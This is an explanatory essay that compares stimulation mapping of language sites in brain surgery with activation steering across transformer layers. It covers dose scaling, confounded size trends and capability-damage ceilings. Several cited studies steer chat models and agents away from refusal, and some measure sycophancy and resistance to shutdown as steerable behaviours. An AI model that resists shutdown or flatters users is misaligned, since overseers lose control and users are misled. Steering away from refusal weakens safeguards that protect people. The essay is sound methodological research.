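When the current sets off an afterdischarge at one site, the surgeon can lower the current limit for all sites or only for that one. In *A speech fluency brain network derived from gliomas* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 115 patients in Shanghai counted aloud while the surgeon raised the current from 1 mA to at most 6 mA. If an afterdischarge appeared, the surgeon reduced the current by 0.5 to 1 mA and used the new value as the upper limit for all later sites.

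Wang, Hays and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial-Temporal Functional Mapping Combined With Cortico-Cortical Evoked Potentials in Predicting Cortical Stimulation*, set a separate current limit for each pair of electrodes in five epilepsy patients, who had the electrodes implanted for several days. At each pair, they raised the current in steps of 0.5 mA to a maximum of 12 mA, or to the highest current that caused no afterdischarge there. They did not count errors followed by afterdischarges. The mapping took one or two days, in sessions of two to three hours, far longer than a patient can stay awake and attentive during an operation.

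To see how each policy affects the map, suppose the surgeon tests four sites in order, with a maximum of 6 mA under the first policy and 12 mA under the second. Stimulating site A at 5 mA causes an afterdischarge, so the first policy lowers the limit for the other sites to 4 mA.

| Site | Current that disrupts naming | Current that causes an afterdischarge | Result with one ceiling | Result site by site |
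|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 5 mA | Silent | Silent |
| B | 3 mA | 8 mA | Positive | Positive |
| C | 6 mA | 9 mA | Silent | Positive |
| D | 8 mA | 7 mA | Silent | Undetermined |

With one ceiling for all sites, the surgeon misses site C. That result also depends on the order of testing. If the surgeon had tested A last, the limit would still have been 6 mA at C, and C would have been positive. With a separate limit for each site, the surgeon finds C, but at twice the current that B needed. A stronger current may reach more of the surrounding tissue, so the result at C may be less precise than the result at B. Site D remains unresolved under either policy because an afterdischarge occurs before any effect on naming. Calling D negative would be a mistake, since the surgeon could not test it properly.

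How often this matters depends on how much thresholds differ. The most useful data come from Roux, Durand and colleagues (2017), who mapped naming in 100 patients with tumors in the left hemisphere, using the same type of pulse throughout. The lowest current that interfered with naming averaged 4.46 mA and ranged from 1.5 to 9 mA. At 13.5% of the sites, only a current above 6 mA had any effect. On these figures, a 6 mA limit would miss about one language site in seven, and a 4 mA limit would miss more. The comparison with San Francisco's 4 mA limit is approximate because the pulses used there last slightly longer (1.25 ms instead of 1 ms).

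Thresholds differed between naming areas within the same patient in 22% of cases. In the other 78%, a current that worked at one naming area would have worked at the others, which is somewhat reassuring for surgeons who use a single maximum current. The average threshold did not differ significantly between the three main language regions, so a surgeon couldn't have predicted a site's threshold from its anatomical region. Raising the current at a site that had already responded changed the size of the area and, in 4.5% of cases, produced a different type of error. Roux and colleagues recommend testing at several currents, up to the highest that avoids afterdischarges.

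Afterdischarge thresholds also vary widely. In 11 epilepsy patients, *Threshold and distribution of afterdischarges with electrical cortical stimulation* found median thresholds of 6 mA in three lobes and 8 mA in the temporal lobe, but individual thresholds ranged from 2 to 15 mA. The differences between lobes were not significant, though with 11 patients only a large difference would have reached significance. *Stimulation Mapping Using Stereoelectroencephalography* reports lower thresholds in some areas, including the motor cortex, the hippocampus and Heschl's gyrus, which processes sound. It also says thresholds change with the level of anti-seizure drugs in the patient's body and with recent seizures.

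Some of the variation in thresholds remains unexplained. In 92 epilepsy patients, Corley and colleagues found that thresholds for movement, sensation and speech varied widely between patients and between regions of the same brain, and that no clinical or demographic factor accounted for it (MDedge, *Why Do Patients Vary in Their Response to Cortical Electric Stimulation?*). *Human perception of electrical stimulation on the surface of somatosensory cortex* found lower thresholds over the motor cortex than over the neighboring sensory cortex in one person with a 64-electrode grid, and a difference in electrical contact did not explain the gap. Thresholds can also change from one trial to the next, according to *Attention, Not Performance, Correlates With Afterdischarge Termination During Cortical Stimulation*.

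### The same push at different depths

A researcher who steers a transformer controls the strength exactly, but a fixed strength is still a different dose at each layer. Adding αv̂, where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one, moves the residual stream h by a distance α at any layer. The length of h, written ‖h‖ and called its norm, changes with depth. When a layer adds its output o, the squared norm becomes

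‖h + o‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·o + ‖o‖².

The norm increases unless o points strongly against h, and over dozens of layers it usually increases a lot. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that a single α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

The later layers respond mainly to the ratio of α to ‖h‖. In most current transformers, each attention block and MLP rescales the vector to a standard length before processing it, so the vector's direction matters much more than its length. If v̂ is at right angles to h, steering turns the vector by an angle θ, where

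tan θ = α / ‖h‖.

The usual correction is therefore to set the push as a fraction c of the current norm:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

Suppose ‖h‖ is 20 at layer 8 and 100 at layer 28. With α = 10, the push is 50% of the norm at layer 8 and 10% at layer 28, and it turns the vector by about 27° and 6°, respectively. Suppose also that the layers are equally sensitive, with each percentage point of push adding one refusal per 100 requests. The depth map will then show 50 extra refusals at layer 8 and 10 at layer 28, and a researcher could easily conclude that refusal is located early in the network. If the relative strength c is instead fixed at 0.1, α becomes 2 at layer 8 and 10 at layer 28, and both layers produce 10 extra refusals.

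The error can also produce a false peak at late layers. Many researchers leave the steering vector at its original length, which also changes with depth. If v had length 4 at layer 8 and 40 at layer 28, adding it once could be a push of 20% of the activation norm at layer 8 and 40% at layer 28. Readers need the norms of both the vector and the activations to tell which way a map is biased. Ablating a direction involves no α, but its strength can still vary with depth, because it removes a component of size |h·v̂|, which may be a large share of the activation norm at one layer and a tiny share at another.

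Researchers calculate relative strength in different ways. Xenos and colleagues use the norm at each token, so the push varies from token to token. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides by the average norm at the layer. The two methods agree when all tokens have similar norms. If one token's vector is ten times longer than average, the first method pushes it ten times harder, while the second barely changes its direction.

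A study can report relative strength without having used it to choose layers. Raj first scanned every layer with α = +1 and −1, after scaling the steering vectors to the average length for that layer, so the relative strength still varied between layers. Raj then tried several strengths at the nine layers around the best-performing one, which would correct a small error but not a badly misplaced window. The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, and 63% to 70% of the way through a Qwen model.

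A separate experiment in the same study did hold relative strength constant. At seven depths, Raj steered toward one behavior with a push of 20% of the average norm and measured the change in six others. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% depth and 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths. These were side effects, not the intended effect, but they suggest that the middle layers of these models are more sensitive and were not just pushed harder.

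### An apparent rise with model size

Unequal doses can also distort comparisons between models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 open models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their main experiment tested whether larger models are easier to steer toward a concept such as Paris. They made a difference-in-means vector from sentences about Paris and neutral sentences, and added it while the model processed neutral prompts. They then measured the change in the probability of words connected with Paris.

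To show what an uncalibrated procedure can do, Wu and colleagues started with settings a researcher might use by default: the unscaled vector, the same coefficient and relative layer for every model, and the probability of the target word's first token as the measure. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew with every increase in size, which looked like an ability that emerges in larger models. But the unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the strength of the intervention differed between models. Nobody in the steering literature had claimed that the effect grows with model size in this way.

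They then changed three things. They set the push as a fraction of the norm. They replaced the readout with a contrast, such as the log-probability of Paris words minus that of Tokyo words. A concept passed if its own direction raised this contrast, the control concept's direction lowered it, and random directions did neither. They also stopped choosing the operating point, the combination of layer and strength, by hand. To avoid rewarding settings that did well by luck, they divided 24 concepts into four groups, used three to choose the best of 15 operating points, and scored the fourth, rotating until they had scored every group.

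| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed operating point | Pass rate, operating point chosen on other concepts | Average effect at the chosen point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14 billion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The fixed operating point was two-thirds of the way through the model, with a push equal to the whole norm (c = 1). Those pass rates alone would suggest that steering stops working in larger models, the opposite of the first result. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the earlier analysis used only eight concepts, so each one moved the rate by 12.5 percentage points. With the chosen operating points, steering worked at every size and the trend was no longer significant. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size (95% confidence interval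 −0.11 to +0.73).

That interval is probably too narrow, because it reflects only variation between concepts, and the five models also differ for reasons unrelated to size. An ordinary regression through the five averages in the table gives a margin of about ±4 around the slope. Wu and colleagues got an interval from −2.87 to +4.05 in a second analysis of the same models, which used three prompts per concept instead of six. They attribute the extra width to the smaller number of prompts, but halving the prompts should make an interval at most about 1.4 times as wide, and this one is eight times as wide. The audit removes the evidence for a rise with model size, but a rise is still possible.

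The second analysis was meant to find out which of the three choices had caused the false trend. It tested all four combinations of raw or relative strength with a fixed or chosen operating point. None showed a significant trend, even raw strength at a fixed point (+0.22, from −0.02 to +0.62). Wu and colleagues conclude that the false trend needed all three faults together, and that correcting any one of them removes it. But all four combinations used the improved readout, so the analysis shows that correcting the readout was enough, not whether correcting the strength alone would have been.

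Every Qwen3 model did best at about 80% of its depth, but the search tried only 40%, 60% and 80%, so the best depth could lie between these or beyond 80%. A separate sweep of four models also found the largest effects in late layers, although Raj found the best layers for behaviors such as refusal much earlier. This difference may be partly due to how the effects were measured. A direction built from sentences about Paris probably raises the probability of "Paris" directly when added near the output, whereas a decision to refuse may need more layers to take effect. Abstract concepts such as freedom were also harder to steer than objects, people and cities, so these results may not carry over to deception or refusal.

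The larger models, from 24 to 72 billion parameters, could all be steered too, but Wu and colleagues tested them on a coarser set of operating points and didn't compare their pass rates with those of the smaller models. The audit also covered three claims about other brain-like features. Only one held up in all 17 models, the claim that a simple linear readout can recover a city's latitude and longitude from the activations. That experiment was the only one of the four that required neither an intervention nor a selection of individual neurons, so neither could distort the result.

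### A ceiling for models

Transformers don't have afterdischarges, but strong enough steering damages abilities unrelated to the behavior under study. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered models from English into Chinese. Under strong steering, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model responded in Chinese to all 200 questions on a science test but gave no valid answers. A researcher who measured only the output language would have recorded complete success. Under moderate steering, the model responded in Chinese 98% of the time and 80.5% of its answers were correct, compared with 92% without steering.

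Raj turned this kind of damage into an explicit limit. The study covered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resistance to being shut down. For each behavior, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect and then tested strengths in both directions. A strength was acceptable only if accuracy held up on three general benchmarks, which test academic knowledge, science and common sense. If Lₖ(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, the rule was

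Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε for all three benchmarks,

where ε is the permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the acceptable strengths, Raj kept the one that changed the behavior most, then tested it on new questions without any further adjustment. The result is a behavior-capability frontier, which gives the largest change in behavior available at each level of damage.

Four models, seven behaviors and two directions make 56 cases. With a permitted capability loss of 1 point, the best acceptable option in 32 of them was not to steer. In the other 24, the effect on behavior held up on new questions 23 times, but capability loss stayed within the limit only 9 times, so 37.5% passed both tests. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed both (72.7%), and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). A change in behavior is therefore fairly easy to reproduce, but a strength that keeps capability loss within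 the limit on one set of questions often exceeds it on another.

The 1-point result partly reflects sample size. Each benchmark had between 1,172 and 1,500 questions in the final test. If steering changes about one answer in twenty, and as many become right as become wrong, average accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval is already wide enough to fail the rule. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to this. Loosening the limit from 3 to 5 points made little difference, so 3 points looks like a reasonable ceiling for these models and benchmarks.

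Even so, the 3-point ceiling missed a lot of damage. At strengths within it, accuracy on grade-school math problems, which were not among the protected benchmarks, fell by 10.24 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this decline was closely related to relative strength (rank correlation 0.819).

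Steering refusal worked poorly when the models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering away from refusal lowered the average score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. On 7 of the 24 refusal prompts, Llama 3.1 never finished its answer when steered away from refusal, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. All of these settings had passed the selection test for capability loss. The results cast doubt on both the limit set on steering strength and the two-option test, which had shown a reliable effect on behavior.

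Surgeons have an advantage here because an afterdischarge shows up in the tissue during the trial, so they can discard that one trial. A benchmark score is an average from a separate test, so a researcher can't use it to identify which of 100 refusals came from a model that had stopped working normally. Repetition, unfinished answers and loss of fluency are closer equivalents to an afterdischarge because they appear in the answer itself. In two of their experiments, Xenos and colleagues counted only strengths at which fluency and relevance both stayed above 85 out of 100.

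A strength that is safe at first may also become unsafe as a conversation continues. Xenos and colleagues chose a strength for each method on a single exchange, then kept steering for 20 turns. With ordinary difference-in-means steering, the share of replies that were at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% to 13%.

The two surgical policies have direct equivalents in depth mapping. A researcher can use one value of c at every layer, or find the highest value that each layer tolerates. The choice matters because layers seem to differ in how much steering they tolerate. In all 20 cases where Srivastav swept a model's full depth, strong steering in the later layers made the output repetitive or otherwise abnormal, typically from about 75% of the way through. Differences in dose may explain part of this, because the strengths were multiples of the distance between the two languages at each layer,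 not fractions of the norm. If late layers are more fragile, a c low enough to be safe there may be too weak to show anything in the early layers. Setting c separately for each layer avoids this problem but gives each layer a different dose, so the map should show the strength used at every layer. A layer where the behavior changes only after general abilities have collapsed is undetermined, like site D.

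### Equal size, unequal effect

Relative strength makes the size of the push comparable, but two pushes of the same size can have very different effects, depending mainly on their direction. In one of Srivastav's tests, steering along the language direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, while a random push of the same size at the same layer made only 2.7% Chinese. If the steering vector at layer 8 captures refusal cleanly and the one at layer 28 is half noise, equal values of c will deliver roughly twice as much of the relevant signal at layer 8, and the map will partly show where the vectors are better.

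The norm can also be a misleading measure of a push's strength. Suppose ‖h‖ is 100, but h has a component of length 99 along one direction that is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about the request. The part that differs between prompts then has length √(100² − 99²), or about 14. A push of 10 (c = 0.1) is only 10% of the full norm, but about 70% of the part that distinguishes one prompt from another. At a layer without such a constant component, the same c would be a much gentler intervention. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that normalization does not guarantee an equal functional dose.

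An intervention's strength can also be measured by its effect on something unrelated. To compare steering vectors with random directions, Raj adjusted the random directions until they disturbed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as each steering vector did, to within 10%. The steering vectors still raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the random directions had almost no effect, so general disruption could not explain the result.

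The same method could set the strength α at each layer of a depth map so that every layer disturbs unrelated text equally. This would correct for constant components and for differences in how strongly later layers amplify a push. But a layer with little influence on the output would need a very strong push to cause the same disturbance as the others, possibly well beyond anything the model encounters in normal use.

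## How the map changes with strength

Even if every layer receives a comparable push, the researcher still has to choose its strength, and that choice can change which layers stand out. The size of the effect forms a surface E(l, c), where l is the layer and c is the relative strength. A dose-response curve fixes l and plots E against c. A depth map fixes c and plots E against l, so it shows only one slice of the surface.

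### More current, more language sites

*Electrical Cortical Stimulation for Language Mapping in Epilepsy Surgery*, a systematic review of 45 studies and 1,196 patients, reports that the number of language errors rose with the current and that most errors occurred at the highest currents.

There are two explanations for this. A stronger current may reach more of the tissue that naming depends on at that site, in which case weak stimulation misses real language sites. Or it may spread into neighboring cortex or the nerve fibers beneath, in which case strong stimulation produces errors at sites that naming doesn't need. Sites that respond only to a strong current belong on the map only if the first explanation is right, and counting errors isn't enough to determine which is right.

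The current needed to make a site positive also depends on the criterion. Hospitals in the review required errors in 25% to 100% of trials. Suppose the error rate at one site rises steadily from zero at 2 mA to 100% at 10 mA. The site becomes positive at 4 mA under the loosest criterion and at 10 mA under the strictest. If the current is limited to 6 mA, a hospital using the loosest criterion would spare that tissue, while one using the strictest might cut through it.

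Some of the best evidence on strength comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation. The coil that delivers the magnetic pulses sits outside the skull, so researchers can repeat a map at several strengths without surgery. *The TMS Map Scales with Increased Stimulation Intensity and Muscle Activation* found that a muscle's map grew with the strength of the pulse but kept the same center and shape. Part of the growth is probably due to stronger pulses spreading to more of the cortex. According to models cited in *TMS Motor Mapping Methodology and Reliability*, even a focused coil activates about 10 cm² of cortex at 130% of the motor threshold, the weakest pulse that reliably moves a resting muscle, and about 35 cm² at 200%.

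However, the smaller map is not necessarily more accurate. *Forearm and Hand Muscles Exhibit High Coactivation* found that raising the stimulation from 110% to 120% of the threshold made the maps of different muscles overlap more. One possible explanation it gives is that the weaker pulses had missed neurons that were harder to excite.

Stronger stimulation doesn't always produce more language errors. *Investigating Stimulation Protocols for Language Mapping by Repetitive Navigated Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* compared 80%, 100% and 120% of the motor threshold in 20 people. Naming errors peaked most often at 100%, while errors from muscle twitches peaked most often at 120%. Only the difference in muscle errors was statistically significant, but it shows that the strongest pulses added interference unrelated to language.

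Current may matter less with electrodes implanted deep in the brain, which stimulate a smaller volume. In *Picture naming*, stimulation disturbed naming at 376 of 1,937 such sites in 66 patients. The median current was 1.2 mA both at these sites and at those where naming was unaffected, so differences in current alone don't explain the result. Some of the unaffected sites might still have responded to a stronger current.

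### What happens to a push in the later layers

The surface for a transformer is easier to analyze, because the equations of the network are known. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens to a steering vector after a researcher adds it. Let F(h) be everything a layer adds to the residual stream, from attention and the MLP together. (Each layer has its own weights, so F differs from layer to layer.) After steering has added αv at layer l, every later layer k computes

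h(k+1) = h(k) + F(h(k)).

Adding up these steps to the last layer, L, gives

h(L) = h(l) + αv + R(α),

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. The push αv stays in the total all the way to the output. R(α) contains the layers' normal contributions and their reaction to the push.

R(α) can't grow without limit, because each attention block and MLP rescales the stream before processing it. In a common version, and leaving out a fixed learned scale for each coordinate, this normalization is

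LN(h) = √d · h/‖h‖,

where d is the number of coordinates. The inputs to attention and the MLP therefore stay within a fixed range, and so do their outputs. It follows that there is some constant B such that every coordinate of R(α) lies between −B and B for every α.

The later layers' reaction to a push is R(α) − R(0), which can't exceed 2B in any coordinate. They may cancel a small push completely, but they can't fully cancel one that exceeds 2B in some coordinate. The bound doesn't guarantee cancellation, and the later layers may amplify the push instead.

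When α is very large, αv is much larger than the other two terms. The final normalization removes its length, so the scores for the next token approach LN(v)Wᵀ, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Here W is the matrix that converts the final vector into a score for each token. A depth map at this strength would show only which words each layer's steering vector produces when converted straight into tokens, not how the model handles a request. At α = 200, for instance, the most likely next tokens under steering toward joy included "happiness" and "laughter".

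For strengths in between, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau analyzed a much simpler model, in which every concept has its own separate set of tokens and training has been perfect. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α increases. Most individual tokens rise to a peak and then fall as a few others take over. The model's average prediction error grows as

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½Vα²

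near α = 0, where V measures how unevenly the steering favors different tokens. In this model the desired effect starts out proportional to α and the damage to α², so a tenth of a small push keeps about a tenth of the effect with a hundredth of the damage.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In all of them, the prediction error had the expected U shape near zero steering strength. The probability of the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but the curve was less regular when they steered early layers, and less regular for lying than for joy. Some irregularities came from how the answers were graded. When they steered a small Gemma model toward "evil", the curve rose early, dipped and then rose again, because the grading model counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise grading prompt removed most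 of the early rise.

### Thresholds between stable states

Later layers do cancel some small pushes in practice. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation x toward a chosen direction u while keeping its length constant,

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

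passed each rotated version through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle θ changed. Slow movement means that the layers draw neighboring points together, and fast movement means that they spread them apart. Activations from real text lay in slow regions, which the team calls basins, with fast regions between them. If a push leaves the activation in the same basin, the later layers tend to reduce its effect. If the push takes it across the barrier, they carry it toward a different state.

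In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the team found one basin for refusing and another for complying. They asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for the following tokens stayed in that basin without further steering. The evidence on refusal consists of only a few illustrative requests.

They tested the idea more thoroughly by steering from English to Chinese at layer 16 of a Llama model. If a fixed push falls short of the Chinese basin for some tokens and overshoots it for others, choosing a strength for each token should work better. The table gives the share of 10,000 test tokens for which the model's top choice was still not Chinese, excluding tokens such as punctuation that belong to no language.

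| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector, no tuning | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Enough to reach the basin for each token | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen with hindsight | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the basin helped only slightly on Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data, and somewhat more on other text. The last row, which matters most for depth maps, shows that the right strength varies considerably from token to token at a single layer, and that the basin's position predicts only part of this variation.

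Thresholds also depend on the direction of the push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six models and recorded the angle at which the change near the output passed a set level. They first tried to use the same level for every direction, but abandoned this because, on one measure, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. They also note that resistance to small pushes is more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement. A weak push at an early layer could therefore have little effect because many layers remain to correct it.

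A smooth dose-response curve can result from prompts that each switch abruptly at a different strength. Suppose each of 100 requests switches from an answer to a refusal at its own threshold. The number of refusals at strength c is then the number of requests with thresholds below c, and if most thresholds are near the middle of the range, the total follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is steeper when the thresholds are closer together. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models steered off topic. It defined the threshold as the strength at which answers scored 30 out of 100 on average, but most individual answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed.

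### Dose-response curves for bias

*CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) measured response curves for four tendencies, including sycophancy and a habit of reassuring the user. Each prompt gave a user's message and two possible replies, A and B, and stopped just before the model chose a letter. The team recorded the score for A minus the score for B. They varied α in small steps, adding the vector at one layer and reading the scores at a later one, as if that layer were the last. This gives a curve for every pair of layers.

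Adding the reassurance vector at the first layer (layer 0) produced a readout that rose steeply with the vector's strength at layer 1 but gradually at layer 11, the last. The paper concludes that the model encodes reassurance early and then dilutes it. A simpler explanation for the steep rise is that layer 1 comes directly after the layer where the vector was added, so the readout there may mostly be detecting the vector itself. The curve at layer 6 also depended on where the vector was added, rising smoothly when it was added at layer 1 but more noisily when it was added at layer 0.

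Adding the reassurance vector at layer 3 made the curve at layer 6 rise with α. Two controls, a random vector and one at right angles to the reassurance vector, left the curve flat. The next-token distribution at the last layer also changed little, so adding the vector had not simply broken the model.

But neither control vector can rule out that the steering vector is partly a vector for the letter A. As Ismail and colleagues describe their data, A is always the reply that shows the bias. The steering vector is the average difference between prompts that end in A and prompts that end in B, so it could capture the letter as well as the bias. A vector for the letter would also score well on the readout. Swapping the letters on half the prompts would fix the problem.

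The team also looks for tipping points, the strengths at which the preferred answer flips. One is near α = 0, which suggests mainly that the unsteered model had almost no preference, so slight steering in either direction could decide the answer. All the results come from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with about 0.12 billion parameters and no safety training, and they concern only the next token. They illustrate the method well but provide little evidence about where a current chat model's biases arise.

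### When two layers' curves cross

An invented example shows how much the choice of strength can matter. A researcher steers a model toward refusal and counts the extra refusals among 100 harmless requests. At layer 10, the effect begins early and soon levels off. At layer 20, it begins later but goes much higher. Let the two curves be

E₁₀(c) = 40c² / (c² + 0.05²)

E₂₀(c) = 90c⁴ / (c⁴ + 0.20⁴),

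where 40 and 90 are the levels they approach, and 0.05 and 0.20 are the strengths at which they reach half of those levels.

| Relative strength c | Extra refusals, layer 10 | Extra refusals, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 36 | 22 |
| 0.20 | 38 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 64 |
| 0.30 | 39 | 75 |

The curves cross at about c = 0.18. On a depth map at c = 0.10, layer 10 looks six times as effective as layer 20, but at c = 0.30, layer 20 looks almost twice as effective as layer 10. Both maps are correct, and each uses the same relative strength at every layer. A claim that refusal is "mainly at layer 10" would be true only for weak pushes.

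Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found real curves that cross, though they compare two uses of a model and not two layers. Pinto steered models toward or away from refusal, both in ordinary chat and as agents with tools, and divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. In all five cases that allowed the comparison, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For one Qwen model steered toward refusal, it ranged from 10.05 to 0.835. This model's fitted curves leveled off at almost the same height in both settings, but the agent curve reached its halfway point at a strength of 20.6 and the chat curve at 33.0. The ratio of 10.05 therefore reflects the agent curve's earlier rise, not a general tenfold difference in how easy the model was to steer.

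Researchers commonly choose a layer at a fixed strength and tune the strength afterwards, which can select the wrong layer when the layers' curves cross. *AmbiSteer* (2026) compared layers at α = +1 and −1, selected layer 21, and only then tuned the strength. In the invented model, comparing layers at c = 0.10 would select layer 10, where no strength could produce more than 40 extra refusals. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tested several strengths for every choice of layers, but it took the range of strengths from the middle layers, and that range might be too narrow for the others.

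*Look Before You Steer* (2026) used one set of steering coefficients for all layers, which proved too strong at some layers and too weak at others. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the output became incoherent. In a 9-billion-parameter model, most of the features steered at layer 36 never reached their thresholds within the range of coefficients tested. A map made from those coefficients would be blank at both layers.

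Even a search over both layer and strength may not identify a single best layer. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports little agreement between steering methods about which layer is best. In one set of results for Qwen2.5-3B, five methods had their best layers between 11 and 25, with scores from 0.835 to 0.864. Because these scores are so close, many combinations of layer and strength may work about equally well, so the exact location of the best one means little.

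### What to report for each layer

Each layer's curve takes more than one number to describe, and four capture most of what matters. The threshold is the lowest strength with a clear effect, and the slope is how fast the effect grows once it begins. The degradation strength is the strength at which the output starts to break down. The peak is the largest effect below the degradation strength, because refusals from a broken model shouldn't count. In the invented example, the threshold is the strength that produces 10 extra refusals, and the degradation strength is c = 0.40 at layer 10 and c = 0.25 at layer 20.

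| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Steepest slope, in extra refusals per 0.01 of c | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Degradation strength | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Peak below that strength | 39 | 64 |

The slopes are almost the same, so a map of slopes would not show the difference between the layers. Which layer is better can also depend on the degradation strength. If layer 20 degraded at 0.15 instead of 0.25, its peak would be only 22, and layer 10 would be the better choice at every usable strength.

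A single number can sometimes describe how a model's response changes with steering strength. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a straight line fitted the response of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well for all five moral values steered (R² of at least 0.90), so the slope summarized each curve. But the researchers had to measure the curves to know that. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found responses that changed direction as the strength increased while the text remained coherent, and describing those requires the whole curve.

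Researchers should first find the strength at which output degrades, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend, and then look for the best effect below it. Otherwise, collapsed output can distort estimates of how hard a model is to steer, as in Pinto's test of an OLMo model steered toward refusal as an agent. The effect climbed to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the output had collapsed. The fitted curve put the halfway point at 37.1, beyond the collapse, and made the agent look much harder to steer than the chat model. Reading the halfway point directly from the data gave the opposite result, and Pinto excluded the case.

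Averages can also hide the breakdown. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) steered four models toward shorter answers. The answers became slightly shorter and then, past a certain strength, disappeared. The median length of the remaining answers would not show this, so the study tracked the share of all answers that failed and treated results as clean only where that share was 10% or less. The same cutoff would work for a depth map, with repetitive and unfinished answers counted as failures too.

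A layer is undetermined if it reaches its degradation strength before its threshold. If the sweep ends before reaching either, the map should give the highest strength tested, since "no effect up to c = 0.2" is a much weaker finding than "no effect". With 32 layers, eight strengths and 100 requests, the full surface requires 25,600 answers, compared with 3,200 for a map at one strength. A researcher can reduce this number by testing every layer at three or four widely spaced strengths and adding more strengths only where the curves change quickly or cross.

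## How an effect travels beyond the site of intervention

A response curve measured at one site does not show where the response arises. Current from an electrode disturbs the tissue around it and also sends signals along nerve fibers to regions several centimeters away. Similarly, in a neural network, a change to the residual stream reaches every later layer. The behavior could fail at any of these places, but the map shows only where the surgeon or researcher intervened.

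### Current and connections in the brain

Current from the electrode flows through nearby tissue and changes the voltage across the membranes of the cells it crosses. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, a meta-analysis of 4,325 stimulation sites, puts this local spread at a few square millimeters.

Signals travel much farther along axons, the long fibers that connect neurons. Axons generally respond to weaker currents than cell bodies do, so a pulse triggers impulses in fibers that start, end or pass near the electrode. An impulse triggered partway along a fiber runs in both directions, so it can reach the regions the site sends signals to and those it receives signals from. If one of those regions is essential for naming, stimulating the site may stop the patient from naming a picture even if the site itself has no part in the task.

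In *Local and distant cortical responses to single pulse intracranial stimulation*, Paulk, Zelmann and colleagues (2022) sent single pulses into 719 sites across 52 patients and recorded the voltages evoked at other electrodes. Within 15 mm of the stimulated site, responses were largest when the pulse went into the boundary between the gray matter, which contains the cell bodies, and the white matter beneath it, which is mostly axons. Beyond 15 mm, stimulating the white matter consistently produced larger responses than stimulating in or near the gray matter. The same current can therefore affect quite different amounts of the brain when applied to two sites a few millimeters apart.

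The likely reason is anatomical. In the visual system, the cortical areas at either end of a fiber pathway extend over centimeters, while the pathway is only millimeters across at its narrowest. An electrode in the pathway can therefore reach fibers from much more of the cortex than one at the surface. This matters in tumor surgery because the surgeon keeps stimulating while cutting down into the white matter. *Unilateral Blinking*, which describes stimulation through implanted electrodes, says that white-matter stimulation is more likely to cause remote symptoms. It treats symptoms that appear below 8 mA as a good guide to location and those that need more current as less specific.

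Stimulation also lasts long enough for signals to travel beyond the site. *Macroscale traveling waves evoked by single-pulse stimulation of the human brain* found that about 14 to 28% of evoked responses in 21 epilepsy patients spread as waves, at 0.1 to 9.6 meters per second. At those speeds, a wave covers 10 cm in between 10 milliseconds and one second, while a surgeon stimulates for three or four seconds.

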